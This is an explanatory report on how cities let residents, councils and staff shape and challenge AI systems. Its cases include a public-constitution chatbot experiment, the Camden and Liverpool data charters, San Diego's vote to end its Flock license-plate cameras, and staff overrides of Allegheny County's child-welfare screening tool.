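The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, to isolate the effect of the constitution. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on being easy to understand, including for people with disabilities.

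The models did equally well on language and math tests, and people who chatted with both noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. It also more often answered questions that have a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, for example, the public model explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

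The public model's answers to opinion survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political views, from very conservative to very liberal. This is probably because participants wanted an impartial chatbot, so the model declined to give an opinion more often. People can want a chatbot to behave a certain way without wanting it to reflect their opinions, so a city that consults residents has to know whether to ask about the chatbot's behavior or about residents' own opinions.

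Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution. They compared its answers with the other model's and found differences that fit the principles. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on designing and testing constitutions, pointed out that previous work had not investigated how far a model trained this way follows any particular principle. The experiment also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. For example, the public wanted clear, concise answers but also wanted the model to avoid giving information without high confidence in it. These aims can conflict because caveats make an answer longer.

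A city that buys access to a finished model usually cannot retrain it, but it could run the same kind of consultation, put the results in the chatbot's system prompt, and test whether the answers changed.

### Local charters and consultations

Local governments have mostly asked residents for principles about data and AI, without connecting the answers to a particular system. In an early example, 19 residents of the London borough of Camden drafted its Data Charter over three Saturdays in September and October 2021, reports Involve, a British charity that organizes public participation. They had help from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The full council approved the charter in January 2022, according to Involve's *Local government*. This gave the residents' work more authority than a consultation report usually has.

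Camden Council's *Developing the Data Charter* explains that the borough chose residents who reflected its population in the 2011 census. That census was already ten years old. In January 2023, a new panel looked at examples of how the council had applied the charter and agreed on changes to it, including a new principle on clear and accessible communication.

Camden Council originally promised a yearly panel to check that projects were following its Data Charter, according to the council's *Camden publishes Data Charter promising safer and ethical use of data*. After the second panel, it decided to replace the panels with "Camden Talks", informal events in the borough's five neighborhood areas. These may reach more people, but someone who drops in for a discussion cannot examine a project as thoroughly as a panel that meets for three days.

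Camden Council's *Our commitments to the Data Charter* keeps one important role for panels. The council will hold a panel before deciding on any proposed technology or use of data that is new to it, which gives residents a say at the most useful time. But this promise probably would not cover changes to existing systems, such as staff lowering a tool's threshold or a vendor updating a chatbot.

The Liverpool City Region, which covers six local authorities in north-west England, held a larger assembly in March 2025. Readers can follow what happened to residents' views in an independent evaluation, *Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation* (Beckett and Fryer-Smith, 2025). The organizers wrote to 21,000 households and selected participants from the replies by lottery, with targets for characteristics such as age, ethnicity, disability and knowledge of AI. The 59 residents who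 took part met for four days, on Thursdays and Fridays. People with no qualifications were much less likely to reply. Only five people who had never heard of AI responded, and four of them later declined to take part.

On the last day, the chair spent lunch grouping and merging the residents' draft principles, reducing them from about 80 to 22, and the residents then ranked these individually. Some did not understand how 80 had become 22, and people at one table were frustrated because they had carefully worded a set of principles to work together. The evaluators suspected that people voted for principles from their own table instead of the ones they considered most important. After comments from residents and the organizations involved, the organizers produced a charter with 11 principles. The assembly had also discussed limiting the use of data to the purpose it was collected for, but the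 final charter did not explicitly include this.

The information residents received may have influenced their views too. The first day included presentations by a public health body, the regional government and the university, which were expected to sign the charter and wanted to use more data. Organizers had planned to cover risks on the second day, but only half the tables discussed them in depth, so the organizers added more material on risks to the third day. Evaluators tracked 28 participants' views on AI's effect on society. Fourteen became more positive and three more negative. The positive shift could be because people had learned more about AI's benefits, or because they had heard more about benefits than about harms.

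All three organizations signed letters supporting the result. Civic Data Cooperative's *The Liverpool City Region Community Charter on Data and AI* (2025) calls on them to list their data and AI projects in a public register, name who is responsible for each and tell people whom to contact to challenge an algorithm's decision. Under the charter, residents should always be able to opt out of AI use, and there must be an independent review at least every two years, so the first is due by summer 2027.

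Beckett and Fryer-Smith note that no single organization owns the charter, so the signatories have to hold themselves and each other to account. One participant thought it was unenforceable because it had no concrete targets. The Civic Data Cooperative, which ran the assembly, is losing its program funding in 2026, though the University of Liverpool says in *Civic Data Cooperative (CDC)* that other bodies in the region will continue its mission. Someone will have to pay for the review and make sure it happens.

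### A million votes in Bowling Green

An online consultation can reach far more people than an assembly. According to *We Asked. You answered*, the results report, 7,890 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast 1,034,868 votes on the future of Warren County between February 14 and March 17, 2025. The participants equaled about 5 percent of the county's population and cast an average of 131 votes each. They used Polis, the platform used in the constitution experiment, and submitted about 4,000 ideas. Google's Gemini model sorted the ideas by topic and wrote some of the summaries.

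The consultation was run using AI, but its subject was what the area should be like in 2050, and residents voted on housing, traffic and restaurants. The case is still useful because it shows what happens to votes afterwards. Eight groups of volunteers reviewed the results along with their own ideas, and a local consulting firm combined their recommendations into nine priorities. The BG 2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) presented these priorities to the county government on April 30, 2026, more than a year after the voting ended.

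Some popular ideas appear clearly in the plan. Redeveloping the riverfront had over 80 percent support, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, and the plan's priorities include investing in it. Other ideas became vaguer in the plan. Residents often raised traffic on Scottsville Road, but the summary of the infrastructure priority refers only to "comprehensive solutions to our workforce transportation needs". That goal would be harder for residents to hold the county to than developing the riverfront, because they would struggle to show that it hadn't been met.

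The organizers stored no demographic data. This protected people's privacy and may have encouraged more of them to take part, but it means nobody can tell whether renters, immigrants or older people voted in proportion to their numbers. Even a million votes can be unrepresentative if most of them come from similar people.

### Advice on principles and control of a setting

Camden and Liverpool asked residents for principles, and Bowling Green asked for ideas about the area's future. None of the three asked residents to choose a setting in an AI system. The table shows what each process produced and what others still had to decide.

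| Process | What participants produced | What was still open | Who decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue | Models that rank recipients for each donation | Whether to follow the recommendation | The dispatcher |
| Public constitution | Statements and votes on how a chatbot should behave | Which statements to keep, and how to balance them | The researchers, and then the model |
| Camden | A charter on the use of data | Whether a project follows it | The council |
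| Liverpool City Region | Principles for data and AI | What each principle means for a given system | The organizations that signed |
| Bowling Green | Ideas and votes on the county's future | Which ideas to pursue | Volunteers, then the county |

Principles are useful because they apply to systems that do not exist yet, but they leave many choices undecided. For example, Liverpool's residents want AI projects not to reinforce existing inequities. When Amsterdam corrected its welfare model, one measure of fairness improved and another got worse, so both supporters and critics of the model could have cited this principle. The right to opt out of AI is easier to check, because a resident can ask to opt out and see whether the request is granted.

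To give residents control of a setting, a city has to ask them about its consequences and commit to acting on their answer. The housing department could run its repairs tool on last year's requests and tell tenants how long they would have waited under each ranking. It might find, for example, that if the oldest requests came first, seriously ill tenants would have waited nine days for heat and other tenants an average of 12 days for repairs. If the most vulnerable tenants came first, seriously ill tenants would have waited two days and other tenants an average of 13. Tenants could vote after discussing these figures, and the department could promise beforehand to use the winning ranking if it was lawful.

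The department would also have to check the result. It could set aside 50 past requests, ask the tenants who took part to order them using the chosen ranking, and compare their order with the tool's. If the tool put a broken latch ahead of a dead boiler, staff would know that its settings did not match the ranking. They could repeat the test after each update.

This takes more work than writing a charter, and a city cannot do it for every setting. It makes the most sense where a few clear options have very different effects on people. If a chatbot has dozens of instructions, residents could vote on a handful of difficult cases, such as whether the chatbot should explain housing law or send every legal question to staff.

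### Objections to participation

**The participants are not representative.** Small groups can leave people out by chance, as well as because some people are less likely to respond. If 2 percent of a region's residents use wheelchairs and an organizer picks 59 residents at random, there is about a 30 percent chance that none of the 59 use a wheelchair. Recruitment targets can fix this for a few characteristics, as Liverpool's did for disability in general, but not for every combination of them. People who lack time, confidence or interest in AI are harder to reach, and they may be the ones a badly designed system affects most.

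Critics of a flawed sample should consider who would otherwise choose the setting, which may be a vendor's engineer. A group of 59 residents in which graduates are somewhat overrepresented still knows more about life in Liverpool than that engineer does. This argument is weaker when a particular group bears most of the harm. A general sample of residents includes few people on welfare, so a city that wants to set a threshold for welfare investigations should recruit welfare applicants directly, pay them and hold meetings when they can attend.

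Residents may be consulted only after the city has made the most important decision. Amsterdam's Participation Council got one variable removed from the welfare model but could not stop the city from scoring applicants. A vote can have the same limitation. If tenants are asked only to rank three ways of using one repair crew, their votes cannot show that they want a second crew. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), which examines an algorithm for assigning students to schools, argues that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of such systems.

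A city can reduce this problem by consulting residents before it buys anything and by including the option of having no AI system. Camden, for example, has promised to hold a panel before adopting a new technology. Consulting late can still be worthwhile if residents can change something that matters to them, but the city should be honest about what they can still change. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people can tire of taking part when repeated consultations produce no tangible results.

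*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticizes the public constitution as "a kind of rule by the majority" that will override the people most affected. That description is not quite fair, because a statement needed support in both opinion groups, but this requirement protects only groups large enough for the program to detect. Suppose 1,000 residents fall into opinion groups of 600 and 400, and the smaller group includes 40 blind residents. The blind residents object to a principle that a city chatbot should answer with maps and pictures whenever possible, and everyone else supports it. Agreement is 100 percent in one group and 90 percent in the other, so the principle passes easily with a score of 0.9.

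Giving affected people more weight, as in the Borda example, would help if the city knows in advance who they are. The city could also ask them separately and publish their answer next to the majority's, so that officials cannot hide a conflict in an average. Neither method works automatically, because a group's claim is not stronger just because the group is a minority. Landlords are a minority too, and some might prefer a chatbot that does not mention tenants' right to use a housing voucher. The law settles that case, but where it does not, someone has to judge whose interests matter more. If an elected council votes on the question in public, voters can at least hold it responsible.

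## How city councils control AI, and the case of license-plate cameras

An elected council can influence an AI system before the city buys it, while staff use it and when the contract comes up for renewal. Much of the recent evidence comes from license-plate cameras, which photograph passing vehicles and turn their plates into searchable records. The table lists a council's main powers.

| Power | What the council decides | Example |
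|---|---|---|
| Approving a contract | Whether to buy, from whom and at what price | Fresno, California, approved 88 license-plate cameras in December 2026 |
| Requiring a use policy | What staff may use the system for | Fresno's new cameras stay off until the council votes on rules for them |
| Banning a use | What no department may do, whichever product it buys | Somerville, Massachusetts, banned face recognition in 2019 |
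| Ordering reports | What departments must tell the public | San Diego's police report each year on their surveillance technology |
| Ending a use | Whether the system continues | San Diego withdrew permission for its license-plate cameras in November 2026 |

By the time a contract reaches the council, staff have usually settled its terms, so members can often only accept or reject it. A use policy lets members set a value without understanding the software. For example, a council could require the housing department to prioritize repairs that restore heat, and let staff choose the settings that achieve this. Compliance with a ban is easier to check than compliance with most policies, but a ban rules out uses that residents might have welcomed.

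A mayor may be able to overrule the council. In September 2026, the council of New Bedford, Massachusetts, passed a temporary ordinance that kept the city's license-plate cameras switched off. Councilor Shane Burgo wanted "tangible" regulation within months, not a permanent ban (Lennon, *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*, 2026). The mayor vetoed the ordinance and proposed his own, which he said could be "the national model". A lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union disagreed (Bianchi, *Mitchell puts forth his own license plate reader ordinance*, 2026).

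A council also cannot vote on a system it does not know about, and departments can acquire cheap or donated software without its approval. Some cities have tried to fix this problem for surveillance technology.

### How a surveillance ordinance works

A surveillance ordinance is a local law that requires public notice and a council vote before a city acquires or uses surveillance technology. San Diego adopted one after a dispute over streetlight cameras, described in PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a republished San Diego Union-Tribune article. About ten years ago, the city agreed to spend $30 million on cameras and sensors for its streetlights. Its Sustainability Department presented them as a way to collect data on traffic and parking. The police took more than a year to realize that 3,000 streetlights contained cameras, and in 2018 they began using the footage to investigate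 crimes. Residents asked who could see the footage and whether the police were watching them. The whole system was off by late summer 2020.

The Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) ordinance was meant to prevent such surprises. It requires the police to disclose each technology and follow a use policy that states what they may do with it. The council votes on whether to allow the technology. Each year, the police report how they used it, whom they shared data with and what residents complained about. The city's Privacy Advisory Board then considers whether the benefits outweigh the costs, whether civil rights are protected, and whether the use should continue, change or stop. A council committee discusses it before the full council votes again.

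The yearly vote is the most valuable step for controlling an AI system, because a vendor can change its product and the police can find new uses for it after the first approval. Without it, a council member would have to reopen the matter.

The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) urged the council to stop using license-plate cameras until the police had fixed several problems. It found that neither the police nor Flock Safety, which ran the camera system, was complying with the ordinance. Nobody at the city appeared to be reading Flock's security audits, and the audit report Flock supplied did not cover privacy. The police had not properly summarized or answered residents' complaints. The contract with Flock was only an addendum to one with Ubicquia, the streetlight vendor, and the board wanted a separate contract specifying Flock's duties.

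The board also questioned the evidence of benefits. The police had reported that the cameras assisted in 11 homicide cases, and the board asked how many homicides the city has in a year. Even that total wouldn't show how many of the 11 cases would have gone unsolved without the cameras. If detectives normally solve three-quarters of homicides and these 11 were typical, they would probably have solved about eight of them anyway. The board acknowledged that the benefits were hard to weigh against the risks, partly because there was little historical data.

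One week after the board's memo, a council committee voted 4–0 to reauthorize the cameras and 53 other police technologies, as Bremer reported in *Council Committee Approves Reauthorization of License Plate Readers for San Diego Police* (2025). The full council also reauthorized them in December. According to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025), hundreds of people spoke, most of them in opposition. The council approved 52 technologies unanimously, the streetlight cameras by 6–2 and the license-plate cameras by 5–3.

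The meeting's comments and discussion lasted nearly six hours. If the two contested systems took half of that time, the other 52 got about three and a half minutes each. That may have been enough for some, but a council that reviews so many systems in one evening depends on others to notice problems. San Diego had no paid professional privacy staff to do this, and the board warned that the work fell to people who might lack the training.

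A council can also weaken its own ordinance. EFF, a digital-rights group whose local allies campaigned for the TRUST ordinance, reports that the council later cut many of the provisions meant to ensure transparency about police technology.

Boston's police repeatedly acquired and used surveillance tools without the council permission that a 2021 ordinance requires, according to *Councillors to push for tougher rule on police use of surveillance tech* (Miller, 2026). In September 2026, all but one of the city's councillors backed amendments meant to stop this. If a department can skip the vote without consequence, the council may learn about a tool only after officers depend on it, when it is harder to refuse.

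A city council can make the results of a prohibited search unusable. The City of Somerville's face recognition ban (2019) forbids city officials from using such a system or any information that came from one, so officers cannot get around the ban by asking another police force to run the search. The ban also excludes the results as evidence in proceedings under the city's jurisdiction, though this may have little effect on criminal trials, which state courts usually hear.

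### The sharing setting in Flock's network

In 2024, San Diego installed hundreds of license-plate cameras, which recorded when and where each car passed. The police could search these records for 30 days, according to EFF. Suppose a driver who is not suspected of anything passes five cameras on the way to work and the same five on the way home. After 22 working days, the database holds 220 records of the car. A single search could reveal when the driver leaves home and on which days the routine changes.

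More than 6,000 agencies in the United States use Flock's system, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025). Agencies can let each other search their records, so a city has to decide how widely to share. The last column of the table applies the state law that Axios describes.

| Sharing setting | Who can search the city's records | Does California law allow it? |
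|---|---|---|
| Off | The city's own police | Yes |
| Selected agencies | Police forces the city has chosen | Yes, if they are in California |
| Statewide | Any participating agency in the state | Yes, but a city can set a stricter rule |
| Nationwide | Participating agencies across the country | No |

The sharing setting is a normative default with unusually large effects. Suppose a city has promised immigrants that its police will not help deport them. If the city leaves nationwide sharing on, an officer in another state could search the city's camera data on behalf of federal immigration agents. This would break the promise without anyone at the city having voted to do so, and the local police might not know about the search.

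California forbids local police and companies such as Flock from sharing license-plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. San Diego's rule is stricter. According to Axios, it allows access only on request and for investigations of specific crimes. A setting that shares the data statewide would therefore comply with California law but break San Diego's rule.

San Diego's system briefly broke that rule. In its *Revised Annual Report* (2025), the San Diego Police Department disclosed that other California police forces could temporarily access its data after the launch. The department added this to the report's section on unauthorized access, saying it had mistakenly left the incident out of the first version. It had told the council and the privacy board in a June 2025 memo. Council members could not tell from the written policy they had approved whether the software followed it. The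 city could have tested this before the launch by asking a neighboring police force to try a search.

Mountain View, in Northern California, suspended its cameras after agencies accessed its Flock data without consent, according to a headline in ABC7 News' *San Jose City Council approves plan to restrict Flock camera data, usage* (2026). The city council voted unanimously in April 2026 to end its contract with Flock, FOX LOCAL San Francisco's *Mountain View joins growing list of cities dumping Flock Safety cameras* (2026) reports.

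Flock says its customers own their data and choose who can search it. Its contract with San Diego also required it to follow the police department's use policy. But the company stored the data and maintained the software, so the city depended on it to apply the policy correctly.

The privacy board concluded that San Diego had no practical way to check independently whether anyone else had accessed the data. Flock provided logs, but these probably covered only San Diego's part of the system and not the Amazon servers it ran on. The board asked Flock to state in writing, at least once a year, that it had followed the policy, had shared nothing beyond what the police had reported, and had suffered no data breaches. Such statements are common in the industry, and a false one could help the city in a legal dispute. However, Flock could sign one in good faith if it had failed to notice a breach.

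### The case for cameras and for sharing

The main argument for sharing records is that cars cross city limits. Chula Vista, El Cajon, La Mesa, National City and Oceanside, all near San Diego, also use Flock. If someone shot a person in San Diego and drove to Chula Vista, detectives could follow the car much faster by searching both cities' records at once than by asking for permission first. The delay could matter a great deal if a kidnapped child were in the car.

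Requiring other agencies to request each search of a city's license-plate data slows down urgent cases, but it means someone has to give a reason first. A city could reduce the delay by letting selected neighboring police departments search immediately for a short list of serious crimes and requiring a request for everything else. The council would then decide which crimes justify immediate access, instead of leaving police to choose between sharing everything and sharing nothing.

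Cameras can also help residents hold the police to account. San Diego's earlier streetlight cameras filmed a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a man who was running away, and prosecutors used the footage to convict the deputy. A city that removes cameras because it fears the police will misuse them also loses this kind of evidence.

In Fresno, Councilmember Mike Karbassi said he could not take away a tool that police had long used to solve crimes, especially violent ones, because he did not want to be responsible for what might follow. His concern is reasonable, but a lack of data makes it hard to know how much a city loses without the cameras. San Diego could now compare the share of crimes its police solved before and after the shutdown, although other changes in crime or staffing would complicate the result.

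### San Diego's vote to end its program

San Diego's council kept funding license-plate cameras in the budget it passed unanimously in June 2026, according to *Mayor Gloria to sign City Council-passed budget, despite reservations* (Gotta, 2026). A vote on a whole budget is a poor measure of support for one item, since members who opposed the cameras also had to consider funding for libraries and recreation centers.

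Councilmember Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the cameras in 2025, withdrew his support that October. The same month, the budget committee voted unanimously to advance a proposal to cancel the Flock contract, as McWhinney reported in *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract* (2026).

Then the public learned that police had used the cameras in an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom the officer allegedly had an inappropriate relationship. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that two more members who had supported the cameras, Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert, changed their position. Together with Whitburn and the three members who had voted no in 2025, they made up six of the council's nine members, enough to override a veto. Mayor Todd Gloria announced that he would not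 veto the decision.

The council normally holds its yearly review in December, but its president, Joe LaCava, moved it up to November 16. With two members absent, the council voted 7–0 to withdraw the police department's authorization to use the license-plate cameras. It also voted 5–2 to withdraw authorization for the streetlight cameras, and it renewed authorization for dozens of other technologies.

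A police spokesperson said that internal investigators had used the cameras in six cases, each involving specific allegations of misconduct, and that the policy authorized such investigations. Campillo called it "inappropriate surveillance" and demanded an audit. If the police were right, the council had approved a policy that allowed more than some of its members realized. A clearer policy would have stated whether officers could use the cameras for employment matters and whether they could track a victim without her consent.

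The council could use the yearly review to end the police department's use of the system without first finding a breach of contract. Withdrawing authorization does not necessarily end the contract, however, and a city may still owe the vendor money, depending on the contract's exit terms.

By noon the next day, every officer had lost access to the system except two administrators who were shutting it down. That Friday, Flock confirmed that it had disconnected its services. Police kept the records they had already saved as evidence, and the city was working with Flock to erase the rest. According to Ludy (2026), in *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras*, Ubicquia agreed to remove the cameras at no cost, and the city expects them to be gone by February 1. San Diego appears to be the largest US city to have switched off a network of mounted license-plate readers.

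The privacy board had recommended stopping a year earlier, but a majority of the council voted in 2025 to continue. The board's objections were mostly about audits, contracts and missing information, whereas the tracking case involved an identifiable victim. Residents and civil rights groups had also campaigned for months, partly because they feared that the Trump administration would use the data in its immigration crackdown. The board's findings may have helped opponents make their case.

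### Cities that kept the technology

San José's council kept its Flock cameras and approved a plan to restrict their use and data. Mayor Matt Mahan praised the police chief for proposing the safeguards and argued that the city could keep using the technology for its intended purpose. Such limits preserve the cameras' benefits for investigations, but the city still has to check that the software and the officers follow them.

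Fresno is replacing Flock's cameras with 88 license-plate readers from Axon, another police technology company. The city council unanimously approved the agreement, which is worth about $26.6 million and includes the readers, on December 3, 2026, as Morano reported in *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents* (2026). It lasts five years, with an option for five more, and the readers will replace Flock's cameras by the time Flock's contract expires in February 2027. Residents had campaigned against Flock for almost a year and raised the same concerns about Axon.

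Even with Axon as its new vendor, Fresno still has to decide how to share the cameras' data, and therefore who may search the records. In November, the city council postponed a draft ordinance on license-plate readers, and two of its members have since held a town hall and private working-group meetings to revise it. Under the December vote, the new cameras must stay off until the ordinance returns to the council for a vote.

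This condition gives residents a chance to influence the rules before the police use the cameras. But the council would have had more leverage if it had written the rules first. It could then have asked for proof that Axon's product could meet them, and chosen another company if it could not. Because the city has already agreed to buy the cameras, council members will be under pressure to pass some version of the ordinance.

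The contract also bundles several kinds of AI. One product, Prepared 911, handles routine non-emergency calls automatically. Fresno's police chief, Mindy Casto, argued that this would help people with emergencies. The service raises different value questions from the cameras, such as when it should transfer a frightened caller to a person and how well it works for callers with limited English. A two-and-a-half-hour debate on the whole package leaves little time for these questions, and the condition about an ordinance covered only license-plate readers.

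Fresno also relied on Flock to host the city's new public page about its camera use, according to KMJ's *Fresno’s New Flock Transparency Page* (2026). If the city does not save that information before its contract with Flock ends, residents could lose a record they might use to compare Flock with Axon.

### Council rules for other kinds of AI

A surveillance ordinance would not normally cover a chatbot that misstates housing law or a tool that ranks repairs, because neither is designed to watch people. Some councils are considering broader rules, including Somerville's, which has already passed a face recognition ban and a surveillance ordinance. Both votes were unanimous, the first for the ban (ACLU, *Somerville Becomes First East Coast City*) and the second, months later, for the ordinance (Privacy SOS, *Victory! Somerville passes surveillance oversight ordinance*).

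As of November 12, 2026, Somerville councillors had introduced a draft ordinance on the city's use of AI, but the council had not adopted it. The ordinance would ban automated housing decisions and police reports written by AI, according to Cortez (2026), in *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use*.

The effect of such bans depends on their wording. A ban on automated housing decisions might not cover New York's voucher tool, because the tool only helps the city choose which families to assess. But a family it ranks low may never get an assessment. To cover such tools, an ordinance would have to regulate ranking and screening as well as final decisions. Likewise, a ban on AI-written police reports has to specify whether an officer may edit an AI draft and sign it.

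In North Adams, another Massachusetts city, Council President Ashley Shade spent more than a year drafting an AI ordinance. Shade combined language from other communities' ordinances and described the draft as a starting point for the city, according to iBerkshires' *North Adams Looks to Regulate AI Use in Public Systems*. This approach makes sense when a city has few examples to follow, as long as someone is responsible for updating the law.

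In Portland, Oregon, Council President Jamie Dunphy has proposed that the city adopt no new AI software for roughly a year. OPB's *Portland considers yearlong moratorium on AI software* (2026) reports that the pause would also stop the city from renewing its current AI pilots unless the council grants an exemption. Systems that the city considers low-risk, such as email sorting and cybersecurity defenses, could continue.

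Dunphy wants time for a new data and privacy office to assess AI's effects and write a framework for its use. The council created the office in 2025, but the city has not hired a director. The city already reviews each proposed AI tool, with stricter checks for riskier ones, but Dunphy doubts that its departments apply the rules consistently. The newspaper Street Roots found that the police planned to use Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, although the city administration had explicitly prohibited them from doing so.

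That example supports Dunphy's concern, but it also suggests a weakness in the proposal, because a department that disregards one prohibition could disregard another. The pause would also delay useful tools, such as an AI program Portland has been exploring to help people apply for building permits. The city was still reviewing how the pause would affect services. A year would be long enough to write rules only if the privacy office got staff soon.

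A pause on new software could also leave in place many choices the city has already made. Most Portland departments have been allowed to use Copilot since April 2026, and a vendor can add AI features to a product the city already has. If the council wants to control these, it will need to define "new AI software" broadly enough to include major updates. The proposal was still pending in late November 2026, and the council had scheduled a discussion for December 2.

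## How residents, staff and courts challenge a system

People who had no vote on a city's AI system can still contest it once it is in use, but most ways of doing so can change a single decision more easily than the setting behind it. For example, if a system ranks housing repairs by cost, an ill tenant who complains may get her boiler fixed, but the system will still rank everyone else's repairs by cost.

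| Route | Who can use it | What they must know first | What they can get | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | The person a decision affects | That the city made a decision about them | A corrected decision | Usually one decision |
| Staff override | An employee with authority to overrule the system | Facts the system missed or misjudged | A different decision | One decision, unless managers study the overrides |
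| Records request | Often anyone | That the system exists, and which documents to request | Documents | Nothing directly |
| Outside testing | Auditors, researchers and journalists with access | How to run or question the system | Evidence of errors or bias | The setting, if the city acts on the evidence |
| Lawsuit | Someone with a legal claim | Enough facts to argue that the city broke the law | A court order, money or a settlement | One decision or the setting |

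### Appeals against one decision

A person who loses a benefit can normally appeal, because the city has to make a formal decision to cut it. But someone a model has only flagged for investigation may have no decision to appeal. Auditors in Rotterdam found that residents could not tell whether the city's welfare fraud model had flagged them, according to Lighthouse Reports and WIRED.

An appeal may also leave the model unexamined. Suppose the model gives a woman in Rotterdam a high score, investigators look into her case, and the city cuts her benefit because it believes she did not report a flatmate. Her appeal will probably depend on whether she had a flatmate. If she did, she may lose even if the model selected her because she speaks poor Dutch. Someone whom investigators visited and cleared has no decision to appeal.

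European data protection law lets people ask what personal data an organization holds about them. *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, says that some welfare recipients in Rotterdam made such requests. From the response, a recipient might learn that the city has an outdated address, which it can correct. But they cannot learn whether the model flags women more often than men, because that comparison requires other people's data.

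US child-welfare agencies disagree about whether to show families their risk scores. Larimer County in Colorado planned to share them if it adopted the tool it was testing, according to the Associated Press' *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. A county manager considered it unethical to withhold them. Oregon did not share the scores from its statewide tool. A family that sees only its score knows that a model was involved, but not which facts raised the score.

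### Staff overrides in Allegheny County

The most closely studied example of staff overruling a model is from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, its child-welfare office has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. The county chose a team led by Auckland University of Technology to develop the tool, through a competitive process that began in 2014, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse, so the tool can affect the decision to investigate only for other reports.

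A call screener gathers information, forms a view and then runs the tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20. A supervisor makes the final decision. The first version contained two models. One predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years of an investigation, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate. Staff saw only the higher of the two scores, and if a family had several children, they saw only the highest score among them.

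If the foster-care score was 18 or higher, the tool labeled the investigation mandatory. Supervisors could still cancel it if they documented their reasons, and they did so for 21 percent of the children with this label.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared what staff did with what the tool would have done alone, assuming it would investigate every child who scored 15 or more. After the county sent corrected data, the researchers repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table shows the share of children investigated.

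| Who decides | Data | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | Original | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | Original | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20 |
| Staff using the tool | Original | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Staff, before the tool | Corrected | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | Corrected | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
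| Staff using the tool | Corrected | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

In both versions, staff more than halved the gap that the tool alone would have produced. The researchers tried cutoffs between 10 and 20. The cutoff of 15 gave nearly the largest gap, but the gap in staff decisions was smaller than the tool's at every cutoff. The researchers also observed and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors, who considered all the information about a family and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

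The dispute over accuracy is harder to resolve. In the original data, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0 percent of children, compared with 46.5 percent for staff using it. In the corrected data, staff were right for 50.4 percent and the tool for 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate.

Better data might not settle the question. The researchers counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. But an investigation can lead to foster care. If staff do not investigate a family when following the tool would have meant investigating, nobody can observe what the investigation would have led to. Staff also had aims other than those the tool was designed for, so a measure based on its predictions does not fully capture whether they did their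 job well.

Allegheny County's Department of Human Services published a response to what it considered inaccuracies in the Associated Press investigation. It also published a response from Carnegie Mellon researchers about how the article described their research.

### Later findings on the Allegheny tool

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) used 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 to examine whether introducing the tool changed what staff did. Before the tool, the county was about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. That gap fell by 3.3 points after the county introduced the tool. The racial gap in removals from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half.

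Rittenhouse and colleagues call Cheng's comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never intended to use the tool without staff. This is a fair point about the tool's actual effect, but a comparison with the tool alone is useful to a city considering cutting staff or removing their power to overrule a model. Two of the 2026 study's three authors built the tool for the county and still work with it, which is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the analysis.

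The two sets of results are compatible. Both show a gap of between 7 and 8 points once staff were using the tool, and they differ mainly on the period before it. Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figure of 7.8 points covers the 19 months before the launch and counts children, while the 2026 study goes back to 2010 and counts reports. The tool therefore appears to have reduced the gap much more in one study than in the other.

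For a city choosing its settings, the more important disagreement is about what caused the improvement. Cheng and colleagues credit employees' freedom to disagree with the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues found most of the improvement among the highest-risk reports, where the default was to investigate. Screeners also differed less from one another after they began using the tool. Both explanations could be right, because a default can limit the effect of a screener's unusual bias while still leaving supervisors able to correct it when it is wrong.

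The default may also have harmed some families. Among the highest-risk reports, the rate of needless investigations rose if "needless" means that no child entered foster care within six months, but fell if it means that investigators confirmed none of the allegations. Neither definition fully measures whether an investigation was worthwhile, because a family might benefit from services without losing a child to foster care.

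Letting staff overrule a tool helps only if they notice when it is wrong. A technical fault gave some Allegheny families incorrect scores during the tool's first year and a half. An earlier study, which Rittenhouse and colleagues cite, found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was incorrect. But *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that the decisions of less experienced screeners matched the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had made decisions before the tool existed. If experienced staff leave, the county's screeners may become worse at judging when to override the tool, even if their right to do so doesn't change.

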